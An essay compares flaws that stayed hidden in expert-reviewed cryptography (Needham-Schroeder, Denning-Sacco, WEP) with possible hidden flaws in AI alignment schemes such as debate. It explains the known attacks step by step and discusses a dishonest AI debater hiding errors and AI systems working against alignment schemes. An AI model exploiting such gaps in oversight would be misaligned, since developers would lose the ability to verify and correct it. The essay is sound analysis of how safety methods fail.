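# Long-hidden flaws in expert-reviewed cryptography as evidence about AI alignment schemes

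## What the comparison claims and the terms it needs

Cryptography is the design of methods that keep information secret, or prove who sent it, while someone is trying to defeat them. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. In both fields, a method can look sound to everyone who has examined it and still fail. Cryptography has a long record of such failures, some of them in fully specified designs that fit on a single page and that experts had read for years. The argument from this record is that alignment schemes that experts find convincing may also be flawed, and that the flaws may take years to find.

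The Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham stated the cryptographic half of this comparison early, in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995). Researchers kept finding bugs in well-known message exchanges years after their publication, even though, as Anderson and Needham remarked, an exchange of two to five messages looks like a program that anyone could get right. They blamed a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will.

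### Ciphers, signatures and protocols

Encryption scrambles a message using a key, which is a string of digits. In shared-key encryption, the sender and receiver use the same key, which they must agree on beforehand. Public-key encryption uses two keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the owner has the private key needed to unscramble it. A stranger can therefore write to the owner in secret without arranging a key first, as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

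The owner of a private key uses it to compute a digital signature from a message, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. Most signature schemes sign a hash of the message rather than the message itself. A hash function computes this hash by condensing a message of any length into a short string of fixed length. Two messages with the same hash are called a collision, and a good hash function makes collisions infeasible to find. This matters because a signature on one message would also be valid for the other. In *Cryptanalysis of MD5 and SHA*, Schneier (2004) called hash functions "the workhorses of modern cryptography", since so many other constructions depend on them.

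A nonce is a value, often a random number, that has a negligible chance of repeating. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, nonces are usually used to distinguish live messages from replayed ones. If Alice sends Bob a fresh nonce and asks for a reply computed from it, an eavesdropper can't answer her with a recording of Bob's reply from last week.

A primitive, in NIST's vocabulary, is a low-level building block of cryptography. Ciphers, hash functions and signature algorithms are primitives. A protocol is a fixed exchange of messages that uses primitives to reach a goal such as proving identity. An implementation is the code that carries out a primitive or a protocol. In *SoK*, a survey of computer-aided cryptography, Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues observe that serious errors turn up regularly in designs and in code, even in widely deployed systems. The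 comparison with alignment concerns design errors, which remain even when the code implements the design perfectly.

A protocol that Denning and Sacco proposed in 1982 shows how a design can fail even when its primitives work. Alice wants to share a new key with Bob. She signs the key and the current time with her private key, encrypts the signed result with Bob's public key, and sends it with certificates for both their public keys. Bob decrypts the message, checks the signature and knows that the key came from Alice. But the signed part does not name Bob, so Bob can re-encrypt it with Charlie's public key and send it to him. Charlie finds Alice's genuine signature on a recent message and mistakes Bob for Alice until the timestamp expires. Martín Abadi noticed this in 1994, as Anderson and Needham recount. Naming the intended recipient in the signed part prevents this attack.

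### What security means, and what counts as a break

Bob's trick is an attack only if the adversary model allows for a dishonest Bob. An adversary model is a set of assumptions, stated in advance, about what an attacker can see, do and know. Anderson and Needham assumed an opponent who controls the whole network. They conceded that this may seem extreme, but cited the experience of satellite television companies, whose customers had put computers between the decoder and the smartcard to tamper with the traffic. For ciphers, the common assumption is a chosen-plaintext attacker, who can have any text encrypted under the unknown key and study the results.

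A security proof is a mathematical argument that a design meets a stated goal against a stated adversary model. Typically, the author shows that anyone who could defeat the design could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. When the claim is quantified, a design is (t, ε)-secure if every adversary that runs for at most time t succeeds with probability at most ε. Barbosa and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. The argument may contain a mistake, which can go unnoticed for years because people write and check most proofs by hand. Or the argument may be correct but the attack lies outside the model, because authors reduce a design to a manageable core before proving anything about it.

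The hard problem may also turn out to be easier than people believed. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, points out that public-key cryptography rests on a handful of such problems, and that too few people have studied them for anyone to be sure that no good attack remains to be found.

A break is an attack that defeats a security claim. It is practical if somebody can run it. Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that stored each customer's PIN on the card in encrypted form but did not tie it to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card and withdrew other people's money with his own PIN. A break is theoretical if it takes less work than the design was meant to require but still too much to carry out. The smallest version of AES, the most widely used shared-key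 cipher, should force an attacker to try up to 2^128 keys. In 2011 cryptographers published an attack on it that needs about 2^126.1 steps, roughly a quarter as many, which is still far too many to run.

Many published attacks don't achieve even that, because they work only on a weakened version of the design. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer. The best attack on seven rounds, which an AI model improved in 2026, takes 2^89 operations and needs the victim to encrypt 2^105 texts of the attacker's choosing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which announced the improvement, calls an attack with these requirements "completely impractical". A count of "broken" designs that included both such results and the bank fraud would mean very little.

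### What counts as an alignment scheme

An alignment scheme is a method, either proposed or already used in training, meant to make an AI system act as its developers intend.

Current alignment schemes rely heavily on feedback. In one common form, people mark the better of two answers from a model, and the developer then adjusts the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. Developers can also train a model towards written standards. Anthropic described both methods in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that accompanies the new model. It trained the model towards the values in a written constitution, and it pays crowd workers for tasks including "preference selection". No theorem guarantees the result, so the developer judges the trained model by testing its behaviour.

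Debate is a scheme that is still mostly theoretical. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for a person to check. Two AIs argue over whether an answer is correct, each attacking the weakest part of the other's case, until the dispute is narrow enough for a human judge to decide. Theorists try to prove that the honest side wins. In 2020 Barnes described an obstacle called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can produce an argument that contains an error somewhere but that the opponent cannot efficiently refute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a way around it in 2025 for a limited class of questions.

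Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) strengthened that repair in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, and their example shows how it works. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and the first debater, Alice, asserts that two thirds do and lists them. If the claim is false, at most half of all papers support it. At least a sixth of all papers are then wrongly on her list, which is at least a quarter of the list. Her opponent, Bob, picks a listed paper at random, so he has at least a one in four chance of finding an error, and the two debate that paper in the same way. If Alice instead asserts that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and a random pick would probably miss that error. The rules let Bob point this out, and Alice then loses.

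The guarantee is structured like a security proof. It holds against a stated opponent, for questions that break down into parts in a sufficiently stable way, and with human judgment modelled as an oracle that anyone can query. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier theory analysed the game between the debaters and largely ignored that debate is meant to be a training method. They also consider a judge who sometimes decides wrongly.

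Experiments on debate have so far been small. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a study with 507 human participants. The accuracy of groups of human judges rose from 45.8% to 65.3% under the best voting rule, while no voting rule significantly helped groups of AI judges. The closest developers have come to using debate is in mathematics. Li and colleagues cite large-scale training in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

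### Discovery delay and removal delay

Statements such as "the flaw stayed hidden for ten years" run two quantities together. The discovery delay is the time from a design's publication to the first public account of the flaw. The removal delay is the time from that account to the design's withdrawal from use. Take two invented protocols with the same dates of publication and withdrawal:

| | Published | Flaw made public | Withdrawn | Discovery delay | Removal delay |
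|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol A | 2000 | 2010 | 2012 | 10 years | 2 years |
| Protocol B | 2000 | 2002 | 2012 | 2 years | 10 years |

Only A is evidence that expert review misses flaws, because its flaw went unnoticed for ten years. Any specialist could have looked up the flaw in B from 2002 onwards, so it would be wrong to say that it also went unnoticed for ten years. In B, the ten years measure how slowly vendors, standards bodies and users acted.

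Long delays in removing a deployed primitive are normal. Johnson (2005), in *Hash Function Lifecycles and Future Resiliency*, put the design and analysis of a hash function at years and its deployment at decades. He gave several reasons for the delays: people consider any security better than none, new products must work with those already sold, and recipients keep checking old signatures long after people stop making new ones.

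The date of discovery can be hard to determine. The programmer Valerie Aurora charted the lifetimes of popular hash functions in stages that run from peer review through "minor weakness" and "weakened" to "broken" and "collision found". The delay for the same function varies widely depending on which stage counts as discovery, so a figure is meaningful only alongside the attack it refers to. The first public account also doesn't show that nobody knew earlier, since an intelligence agency or a criminal who finds a flaw has good reason to keep it secret. Flaws that nobody has found yet have no discovery delay to measure, so averages over known flaws leave out those that have stayed hidden longest.

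### The argument in numbered premises

1. People competent to find flaws examined certain cryptographic designs.
2. Those designs contained serious flaws, which the examiners failed to see for years.
3. Such failures are reasonably common among reviewed designs, so the famous cases are not freak accidents.
4. Alignment schemes resemble those designs in the respects that decide whether reviewers find a flaw.
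5. Therefore an alignment scheme that experts have reviewed and found convincing has a substantial chance of containing a serious flaw, and the flaw may go unnoticed for years.

A single example of expert error is enough to support the weaker conclusion that experts might be wrong about some alignment scheme, which hardly anyone would deny. Premises 3 and 4 are meant to support the words "substantial chance" and "for years" in the stronger conclusion.

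Premise 1 requires expert review, not just publication or adoption. Twelve years passed between Denning and Sacco's protocol and Abadi's discovery of its flaw, but that does not show how many people competent to find the flaw looked for it. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, describes a client with no cryptographic training who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's firm broke the first version in a day, the second in two days, and then the third. The fourth survived the 40 hours that the contract paid for, which satisfied the client. By Schneier's account, most designs that pass such a first look never get another. In *Schneier's Law*, he asks for years of analysis by the best cryptographers as evidence, because anyone can devise a cipher that he himself cannot break. Standards competitions come closer to that and leave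 a record. For example, the signature scheme HAWK went through two rounds of expert review over two years before an AI model found a much better attack on it in 2026.

Premise 2 depends on whether the flaw was hidden or ignored, and the best-known cases differ on this. The flaw in the Needham-Schroeder protocol went unnoticed for seventeen years. But the wireless security protocol WEP and the hash function MD5 stayed in use long after researchers had published their weaknesses, and cryptographers suspected a backdoor in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG years before it was withdrawn.

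Premise 3 needs a base rate, the share of all comparable designs that turned out to be flawed. People retell the Needham-Schroeder story because it is remarkable that a flaw in three short messages went unnoticed for seventeen years. A list of such stories doesn't include the total number of comparable designs, so it would look the same whether one reviewed design in five had a hidden flaw or one in five hundred.

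Alignment researchers disagree most about premise 4. A cryptographic design is short and exact, and the proof of a break is often a program that recovers the key, which anyone can run. If experts miss flaws under those conditions, they could well miss more in a training method whose effects nobody can fully specify. But a cipher has to withstand every attack a determined enemy can devise, while an alignment scheme faces such an enemy only if the AI system, or someone using it, is working against the scheme. The resemblance also varies by scheme. Debate has stated assumptions and a theorem, much like a protocol with a security proof. Training on preferences has neither, and its developers discover its flaws largely by using it.

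## Needham-Schroeder: a three-message protocol whose flaw took seventeen years to find

*Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) described several protocols that let two network users confirm each other's identity. One of them uses public-key encryption and has a core of three short messages. In 1995 Gavin Lowe of Oxford University showed that an intruder can exploit those messages to impersonate someone else. By then experts had commented on drafts of the paper, criticised the published protocol and even offered a proof that it worked.

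### The three messages

The full protocol has seven messages, but in four of them Alice and Bob only fetch each other's public keys from a server. Users who already hold the keys can skip those four. In the remaining three, Na is a nonce that Alice has just made up and Nb is one that Bob has just made up:

1. Alice sends Bob {Na, Alice}, encrypted with Bob's public key.
2. Bob sends Alice {Na, Nb}, encrypted with Alice's public key.
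3. Alice sends Bob {Nb}, encrypted with Bob's public key.

Message 1 doesn't prove to Bob that Alice sent it, because anybody can write her name and encrypt it with his public key. When Alice receives message 2, she seems entitled to conclude that it came from Bob, because only he could open message 1 and find Na, and that it is recent, because she created Na for this exchange. Bob reasons in the same way about message 3. Only Alice could open message 2 and find Nb, so she must be at the other end.

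Bob still needs a way to tell Alice's later messages from forgeries. Alice can sign them, or she can number them from a secret starting point, so that a forger who does not know it cannot guess the right number. Needham and Schroeder also proposed using the nonces Na and Nb as these starting points.

### Two interleaved runs

Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, assumed that the intruder, here called Mallory, is a registered user of the network with his own pair of keys. Mallory can intercept any message and send any message he can construct, but he can't guess a nonce or decrypt a message encrypted with someone else's key. The attack starts when Alice opens a session with Mallory, who then starts a second run of the protocol with Bob in Alice's name.

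| Run and message | From and to | Contents | What Mallory knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, message 1 | Alice to Mallory | {Na, Alice}, for Mallory | Na |
| Second run, message 1 | Mallory, as Alice, to Bob | {Na, Alice}, for Bob | Na |
| Second run, message 2 | Bob to Alice, intercepted by Mallory | {Na, Nb}, for Alice | Na, and a copy of a message he cannot open |
| First run, message 2 | Mallory to Alice | the same message, unchanged | Na, and the unopened copy |
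| First run, message 3 | Alice to Mallory | {Nb}, for Mallory | Na and Nb |
| Second run, message 3 | Mallory, as Alice, to Bob | {Nb}, for Bob | Na and Nb |

Mallory needs Nb from Bob's intercepted reply, but only Alice can decrypt that message, so he forwards it to her. Alice expects Mallory to return Na together with a nonce of his own, and the message has exactly that form. She takes Nb for Mallory's nonce and sends it back to him, encrypted with his key. Mallory can now answer Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice. Alice correctly thinks that she has completed an ordinary session with Mallory.

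Anderson and Needham compared this to a trick the mathematician John Conway had pointed out. Anyone can beat a grandmaster at postal chess by playing two at once, white against one and black against the other, and relaying each one's moves to the other.

The damage depends on what Bob does next. If Bob is a bank that accepts the two nonces as proof of identity, Mallory can include them in a request to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to his own. Lowe gave this example, and earlier authors had recommended using the nonces this way. If Bob requires signatures instead, the transfer fails. But Meadows pointed out in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* that Bob would still wrongly think Alice had opened a session with him.

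The repair is to put Bob's name inside message 2, which becomes {Na, Nb, Bob}. When Mallory forwards this, Alice sees Bob's name where she expects Mallory's, and she stops. Abadi and Needham (1994), in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, had already advised designers to mention a party's name in a message whenever the meaning of the message depends on it. Needham and Schroeder had even followed this rule in the shared-key protocol of their 1978 paper, where the server's reply to Alice has to include Bob's name, and they explained what an intruder could do if it were left out.

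### Searching for the attack by machine

In his 1995 paper, Lowe only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe. The following year, his *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* analysed both the original and repaired versions with a model checker called FDR. A model checker is a program that works through every sequence of events a system can produce and compares each with a specification. FDR takes descriptions written in CSP, a notation for processes that exchange messages.

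Lowe wrote one process for Alice, who starts the protocol, and one for Bob, who responds. Each process has a single nonce, so it can take part in only one run. Alice's process sends message 1, waits for a reply, and sends message 3 if the reply contains her nonce. Otherwise, it halts.

The third process was the intruder. Lowe listed what it could do at any moment: read or remove any message, open those encrypted with its own key, replay the others unopened, and build new messages from nonces it had learned. It kept track only of the nonces it knew and the encrypted messages it had stored. Lowe did not program in any particular attack, but the process could carry out any attack made up of these moves, so he could call it the most general intruder.

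The specification used two kinds of marker event. One records that a party has begun a run with a named partner, and the other that a party has accepted a named partner as genuine. Bob may accept Alice only if Alice has begun a run with Bob, and the same rule applies with the roles exchanged. A trace is a sequence of events, and the protocol fails if any trace breaks either rule. FDR builds traces step by step and reports the first violation it finds, which Meadows notes is also the shortest.

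FDR found no trace in which Alice accepted Bob without Bob having taken part. When it checked Bob's side, it returned the six messages in the table above. The 1978 protocol therefore assures Alice that Bob is taking part, but it doesn't assure Bob that Alice is trying to talk to him.

When Lowe added Bob's name to message 2, FDR found no violation. But the search covered only one Alice and one Bob, with one run each. An attack might need several runs, a third honest user, or a user who plays both roles, and no finite search can cover every combination. Lowe therefore proved by hand that if an attack existed on a system of any size, one would also exist on the small system. Since FDR had found none there, the larger systems were safe too, at least against the intruder he modeled and with unbreakable encryption. According to Meadows, the proof relies on lemmas about what an intruder must know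 before he can produce a message containing a nonce or answer a challenge based on one.

It is not quite certain that the model checker FDR found the attack before Lowe did. Meadows credits FDR, and Lowe wrote in 1996 that he had used it to discover an attack, but he had published the same attack a year earlier without mentioning any tool. The attack is short enough to find by hand. It takes six messages once someone supposes that the intruder has his own key and that Alice might contact him. With FDR, Lowe didn't have to think of the attack himself, but he still had to give the intruder a key of his own.

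### What the 1989 proof left out

Several capable people had looked at the protocol without making that assumption. Needham and Schroeder thanked eight readers, including Ron Rivest, an inventor of the first public-key encryption algorithm, for careful comments on drafts. In 1981 Denning and Sacco noticed that the key server's messages don't prove that a key is current, so an intruder could replay an old key he had compromised. They also criticised the shared-key protocol, where an enemy with an old session key could impersonate a user indefinitely. The designers took up that criticism in *Authentication Revisited*. All this was expert review, though not all of it concerned the three messages. In 1996 Meadows still called the shared-key protocol the more famous of the two.

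Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) examined the protocol most closely, in *A Logic of Authentication*. They devised a logic to determine what each party is entitled to believe after each message. If Alice believes that only she and Bob know a secret, and she receives a message containing it, she may believe that Bob once sent that message. If she also knows that part of the message is fresh, for instance because it includes her new nonce, she may believe that Bob still believes what he said. And if she regards Bob as an authority on the matter, she may believe it herself.

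These rules apply to statements, so an analyst must first translate each encrypted message into one. Burrows and colleagues called the result an idealised protocol. The real message 2 contains only Na and Nb, but their idealised version contains the statement that Nb is a secret shared by Alice and Bob, with Na as evidence of who is making the statement. They idealised message 3 similarly, and justified both translations by arguing that neither party would send the message without believing the corresponding statement. They also had to assume some initial beliefs, including Bob's belief that Nb is a secret between him and Alice.

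From these premises they derived the result the designers wanted, that Alice and Bob each end up believing that the other regards the nonces as shared secrets. The only weakness they flagged was one Denning and Sacco had already raised, that each party has to assume the other's public key is fresh. They also suggested that Alice could include Na in later messages to Bob to show that she sent them. Lowe's imaginary bank mistakenly followed this advice.

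Lowe called the proof incorrect, but its deductions contain no obvious error. Comparing the idealised messages with the attack shows the problem. When Alice opens message 2 during the attack, she concludes that she shares Nb with Mallory, which the real message allows because it names nobody. The idealised message names Bob, as the real one does after Lowe's repair, so Burrows and colleagues had in effect analysed something closer to the repaired protocol than to the published one. Their assumption about Nb also fails during the attack, because Alice has passed Nb to Mallory before Bob relies on its secrecy.

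Yatapanage and Jones (2024), in *Using Rely/Guarantee to Pinpoint Assumptions underlying Security Protocols*, spelled out the inference that Alice gets wrong. If she sends someone a secret and it comes back with a second secret, she assumes that the recipient created the second one. In the attack, she sends Na to Mallory, but Bob creates Nb.

Burrows and colleagues said early in their paper that they would not deal with untrustworthy participants or the unauthorised release of secrets. Lowe's attack needs both, since Mallory is an untrustworthy participant who passes Alice's nonce to Bob. Meadows says this is why the logic missed the attack. The proof is sound for networks whose registered users are all honest, but Lowe read it as a claim about networks in general, for which it is unsound.

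The same paper contains a failure that this exclusion doesn't excuse. In Burrows's Wide-mouthed-frog protocol, Alice sends a new key and the current time to a trusted server, which passes the key on to Bob with an updated time. The authors called their analysis "almost trivial" and derived the desired beliefs. By 1995 Anderson and Needham were citing the protocol as an example of faulty design. An eavesdropper, who doesn't need to be a registered user, can send the server's message back to it as though Bob wanted to share the key with Alice, and the server will issue the key again with a newer time. By repeating this, he can keep an old key valid until he finds a way to steal it.

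Paulson's *The Descent of BAN* lists further limits of BAN logic. The logic ignored everything sent without encryption, so it could "verify" a protocol that broadcast the secret key. Burrows and colleagues also proposed a simplification of the Otway-Rees protocol that would have let an intruder pose as Bob even when Bob was absent. Yet they also used the logic to find two weaknesses in a draft of the international standard X.509, one of them while they were still translating the messages into the logic. Anderson and Needham later remarked that most of the work is in this translation and that any bug is usually obvious once it is done. But translating the Needham-Schroeder messages hid the bug, because the translation supplied the missing name.

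### A flaw or a change in the question

Needham did not accept that Lowe had broken his protocol. Paulson, in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, remembers him as "jolly annoyed". Bella, in *What is Correctness of Security Protocols?*, reports Needham's reply that he and Schroeder had designed the protocol for closed environments in which the attacker was an outsider, so Alice could never have opened a session with the attacker. Anderson and Bond, in *Protocol Analysis, Composability and Computation*, likewise say, when discussing the old-key problem in the shared-key protocol, that the inventors claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders.

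Paulson takes Needham's side. The 1978 paper assumes an intruder who controls the network and can alter, copy, replay and invent messages. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published the standard model, in which the intruder is also a registered user, five years later. Paulson also quotes Needham and Schroeder offering their service to "principals that choose to communicate securely". He concludes that the protocol is correct by its own criteria, and that hardly anyone noticed what those criteria were.

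The 1978 paper does not settle the matter, and the quoted sentence is weaker evidence for Paulson's reading than it looks. In the sentence after it, Needham and Schroeder say they have not considered how to force all communication to be secure, so they seem to mean users who opt in, including Mallory, rather than users who are honest. Their explanation of the shared-key protocol also counts against Paulson's reading. They warned that if the server's reply omitted Bob's name, an intruder could substitute another name in the request and Alice would unknowingly talk to the wrong person. That person has to be a registered user, because the server looks up his key. So they had at least thought about an intruder steering Alice to the wrong insider, though they didn't say whether this insider might be hostile. On the other hand, they described the intruder's powers with some care and never gave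 him an account on the network.

Users who trust each other still need an authentication protocol, because an outsider could impersonate one of them. Some critics told Needham otherwise, but a better objection is that few networks have only honest users. Anderson and Bond observe that dishonest insiders later displaced the outside hacker in researchers' threat models.

Whether Lowe's attack succeeds also depends on what Bob is supposed to learn. Bella explains that the weakest definition of authentication requires only that Alice is active somewhere on the network. Lowe's attack does no harm by that definition, since Alice is active. But it succeeds under a slightly stronger definition, which requires that Alice is running the protocol with Bob. Yatapanage and Jones complain that neither the 1978 paper nor Lowe's version states the protocol's overall goal. They add that even the repaired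 protocol cannot achieve one natural goal, that only the two partners know both nonces, because a dishonest partner can always pass them on.

An outsider can also break the protocol if Alice's software does not check whether a value is a nonce or a name. Meadows found such an attack with the NRL Protocol Analyzer, a tool that works backwards from an insecure state to check whether an intruder could have caused it. Mallory writes to Bob as Alice, using a nonce of his own, then intercepts Bob's reply and sends it to Alice as if it were the first message of a new run. The second item in a first message should be the sender's name, so Alice reads Nb as a name and asks the key server for the public key of a user called Nb. She does not encrypt this request, so Mallory can read Nb from it.

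Meadows acknowledged that proper formatting of names and nonces would prevent this. Paulson criticizes attacks that ignore such differences in format, since message fields have fixed lengths. He attributes these attacks to the high value the security community places on new attacks. A researcher who counts every published attack as a flaw will therefore find more flaws, and different discovery delays, than one who counts only attacks that could work on a real system.

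If Needham and Schroeder meant to protect users from each other, their design was flawed from the start, and the flaw went undiscovered from December 1978 to the middle of 1995. That is about sixteen and a half years, which people round up to seventeen. On this reading, the case is strong evidence that experts can miss an error in a very small design.

If Needham and Schroeder meant only to keep outsiders out, the protocol contained no error for reviewers to miss. The delay then measures how long people took to ask whether it was also secure against dishonest users. That count could fairly start in 1983, when Dolev and Yao's model made the dishonest user a standard assumption, which leaves about twelve years. On this reading, the reviewers failed to notice that people had begun to rely on the protocol in conditions it was not designed for. Whatever its designers intended, anyone who used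 it on a network with dishonest users was exposed.

### Denning-Sacco and why such flaws last

This case is usually cited alongside Denning and Sacco's public-key protocol, in which Bob can pose as Alice to a third person. That flaw took twelve years to find if the protocol dates from 1982, as Anderson and Needham say, or thirteen if it dates from 1981, the year Lowe and others give for Denning and Sacco's paper on key distribution.

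In both cases the attacker is a dishonest user whom Alice chose to contact, and each attack is possible because one name is missing. Both flaws went unnoticed for more than a decade and were then discovered about a year apart. This suggests that researchers had a single blind spot, concerning insiders, and found both flaws when they began to look there. If so, the two long delays are weaker evidence about expert review in general than two unrelated failures would be.

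Anderson and Needham's explanation is that it is hard to simulate the behaviour of the devil. A designer can check a new protocol against every known mistake, but now and then somebody thinks of a new one. Needham and Schroeder closed their 1978 paper by warning that protocols like theirs were prone to "extremely subtle errors that are unlikely to be detected in normal operation" and calling for techniques to verify them. When everyone is honest, the flawed protocol and the repaired one work equally well, so no number of successful sessions would have exposed the flaw.

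Anderson and Needham also thought that much faulty protocol design came from trying to encrypt less. Encryption took a lot of computation, so designers left out names to shorten the part of a message that they had to encrypt.

They proposed the explicitness principle, under which designers should put into each message whatever names, types and evidence of freshness its meaning requires. Designers should also state their starting assumptions, their goals and any property of the encryption algorithm that an attacker could use. Adding a name to message 2 defeats Lowe's attack, and adding a label that distinguishes nonces from names defeats Meadows's. If the 1978 paper had plainly stated whether the intruder could be a registered user, reviewers would have known where to look, and Needham and Lowe would have had much less to disagree about.

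Anderson and Needham did not claim that such rules were sufficient, and Needham had recently seen how hard they are to apply. Thomas Woo and Simon Lam had designed a login protocol in which a server confirms Alice's identity to Bob's machine. In 1994 Needham repaired it by adding Alice's name to the last message. A year later he and Anderson pointed out that this was not always enough. The protocol still didn't tell the server which machine Alice was trying to log on to, so Bob's name had to be added as well.

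## WEP and MD5: weaknesses published years before the designs were abandoned

WEP and MD5 have quite different histories from the Needham-Schroeder protocol, though all three often appear together in lists of cryptographic designs whose flaws escaped notice. WEP (Wired Equivalent Privacy) was the first encryption standard for Wi-Fi. IEEE, the engineering association that writes Wi-Fi's underlying technical standard, adopted it in 1997, and outsiders began to publish serious flaws in 2000. Ron Rivest designed the hash function MD5 in 1991 and published it in 1992, and cryptographers reported its first weakness a year later. People kept using both designs for years after these warnings, and thieves and spies exploited the flaws.

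### Repeated keystreams

WEP encrypts with RC4, a stream cipher also designed by Rivest. A stream cipher expands a key into a long string of random-looking bits, called the keystream. The sender combines the message with the keystream bit by bit using XOR, written ⊕, which gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The receiver generates the same keystream and XORs it with the encrypted message to recover the original.

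A stream cipher must never use the same keystream twice. Suppose the keystream begins 0110. Alice encrypts 1010 with it and gets 1100, then encrypts 0011 with it and gets 0101. An eavesdropper who XORs the two encrypted messages gets 1001, which is also the XOR of the two original messages, because the keystream cancels out. If he knows one message, he can work out the other. Even if he knows neither, ordinary text is often predictable enough for him to separate them.

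WEP varies the keystream by putting a 24-bit initialisation vector (IV) in front of the secret key for each packet. The sender transmits the IV unencrypted so that the receiver can generate the same keystream. But most networks used one secret key for all users and rarely changed it, so two packets with the same IV nearly always had the same keystream.

WEP has N = 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible IVs. If senders choose them at random, the chance that n packets all have different IVs is about e^(−n²/2N). This chance falls to one half at n = √(2N ln 2), or about 4,800 packets, and to one in a hundred at about 12,400. Repeats are likely this early because any two packets can match, and n packets form about n²/2 pairs. For the same reason, a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday.

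Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner (2001), in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, considered a busy access point, the radio station that connects Wi-Fi users to the wired network, sending 1,500-byte packets at 5 million bits a second. At that rate, about 417 packets a second, randomly chosen IVs have an even chance of a repeat within twelve seconds. A sender that uses the IVs in order avoids early repeats but runs out in about eleven hours. The network cards they examined restarted from zero each time someone inserted them into a laptop, so low-numbered IVs recurred often. The standard did not require a new IV for each packet.

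An attacker can email a user a message and capture its encrypted form when the user collects it over Wi-Fi. XORing the two gives the keystream for that IV, which the attacker can reuse. A table of keystreams for every IV would take about 24 gigabytes. Longer secret keys do not help, because the size of the table depends only on the length of the IV.

IEEE's *WEP* (1994), the original proposal, noted that statistical methods might reveal the key if the keystream stayed fixed, and relied on frequent changes of the initialization vector (IV) to prevent this. But it specified an IV of only 16 bits, and random 16-bit values have an even chance of repeating after about 300 packets. The committee later settled on 24 bits, which was still far too few.

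### Altering messages through a linear checksum

WEP senders add a short value called a checksum to each message and encrypt the two together. The receiver recomputes the checksum to detect changes. The designers chose CRC-32, a common checksum for catching random transmission errors. It does not protect against deliberate changes because it is linear: c(x ⊕ y) = c(x) ⊕ c(y).

WEP XORs a message M and its checksum c(M) with a keystream K, so the encrypted packet is K ⊕ (M, c(M)). To flip certain bits of M, an attacker writes a pattern D with a 1 in each of those places and a 0 elsewhere, then XORs the packet with (D, c(D)). The result is K ⊕ (M ⊕ D, c(M) ⊕ c(D)). Because the checksum is linear, c(M) ⊕ c(D) equals c(M ⊕ D), the correct checksum for the altered message. The receiver therefore accepts it, although the attacker knew neither the key nor the message.

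Borisov and colleagues also used this to read messages. An attacker intercepts a packet and changes its destination to the address of his own computer on the internet. The access point, which has the key, decrypts the packet and forwards it to him. If the network has no internet connection, he can flip a chosen pair of bits and see whether the recipient acknowledges the packet. From this he learns whether the two bits differed, and by repeating the test he can recover almost all of the message.

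WEP's login check was even easier to defeat. The access point sends a random challenge unencrypted, and the user must return it encrypted. An eavesdropper who sees both can XOR them to get the keystream, and can then answer every later challenge by reusing the same IV. A keyed checksum, which only someone with a secret key can compute, would have prevented all these forgeries.

### Recovering the key

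Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir (2001), in *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4*, showed how to find the secret key just by listening. RC4 starts with a list S of the numbers 0 to 255 in order and shuffles it in 256 steps. At each step, a pointer i moves one place along the list, a second pointer j moves forward by S[i] plus the next byte of the key, and RC4 swaps the entries at i and j. All sums wrap round at 256. In WEP, the first three bytes of the key are the initialization vector (IV). An eavesdropper can read these bytes and so work through the first three steps.

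To find the first secret byte, the attacker looks for packets whose IV is (3, 255, V), where V is any value. The first two steps of the shuffle leave S[0] = 3 and S[1] = 0. Unless the third step changes these entries, the fourth step moves a new number into S[3], and the secret byte determines which number. RC4's first keystream byte is the entry at position S[1] + S[S[1]], which in this case is S[3]. If the rest of the shuffle doesn't change S[0], S[1] or S[3], which happens about 5% of the time, the first keystream byte is the number that the fourth step put in S[3].

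The eavesdropper can work out that keystream byte because the first data byte in every WEP packet is a known constant. He looks up where the keystream byte's value stood before the fourth step, which tells him how far j jumped, and a subtraction gives him the secret byte. If later steps have disturbed the entries, the answer is effectively random. Wrong answers are spread over 256 values while the right one recurs, so about 60 suitable packets give him a better than even chance of identifying it. He then treats that byte as known and finds the next in the same way.

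About one random IV in 22,000 is suitable, so an attacker needs about 1.3 million packets to collect 60. At the rate that Borisov and colleagues assumed, this takes less than an hour. By then, manufacturers had lengthened the secret key from 40 bits to 104, which they advertised as 128 by counting the IV. The longer key multiplies the work of trying every key by 2^64, but the work of this attack by only 2.6.

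In the 1994 proposal, the designers wrote that senders could safely transmit the IV unencrypted because it revealed nothing about the secret key. This is false when the RC4 key is the IV followed by the secret. Web browsers of the time also used RC4 but were not vulnerable, because they hashed the IV and secret together to make the RC4 key. In August 2001, Stubblefield, Ioannidis and Rubin reported in *Using the Fluhrer, Mantin, and Shamir Attack to Break WEP* that they had recovered the 128-bit key of a working network, with its administrator's permission.

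### Who had reviewed WEP

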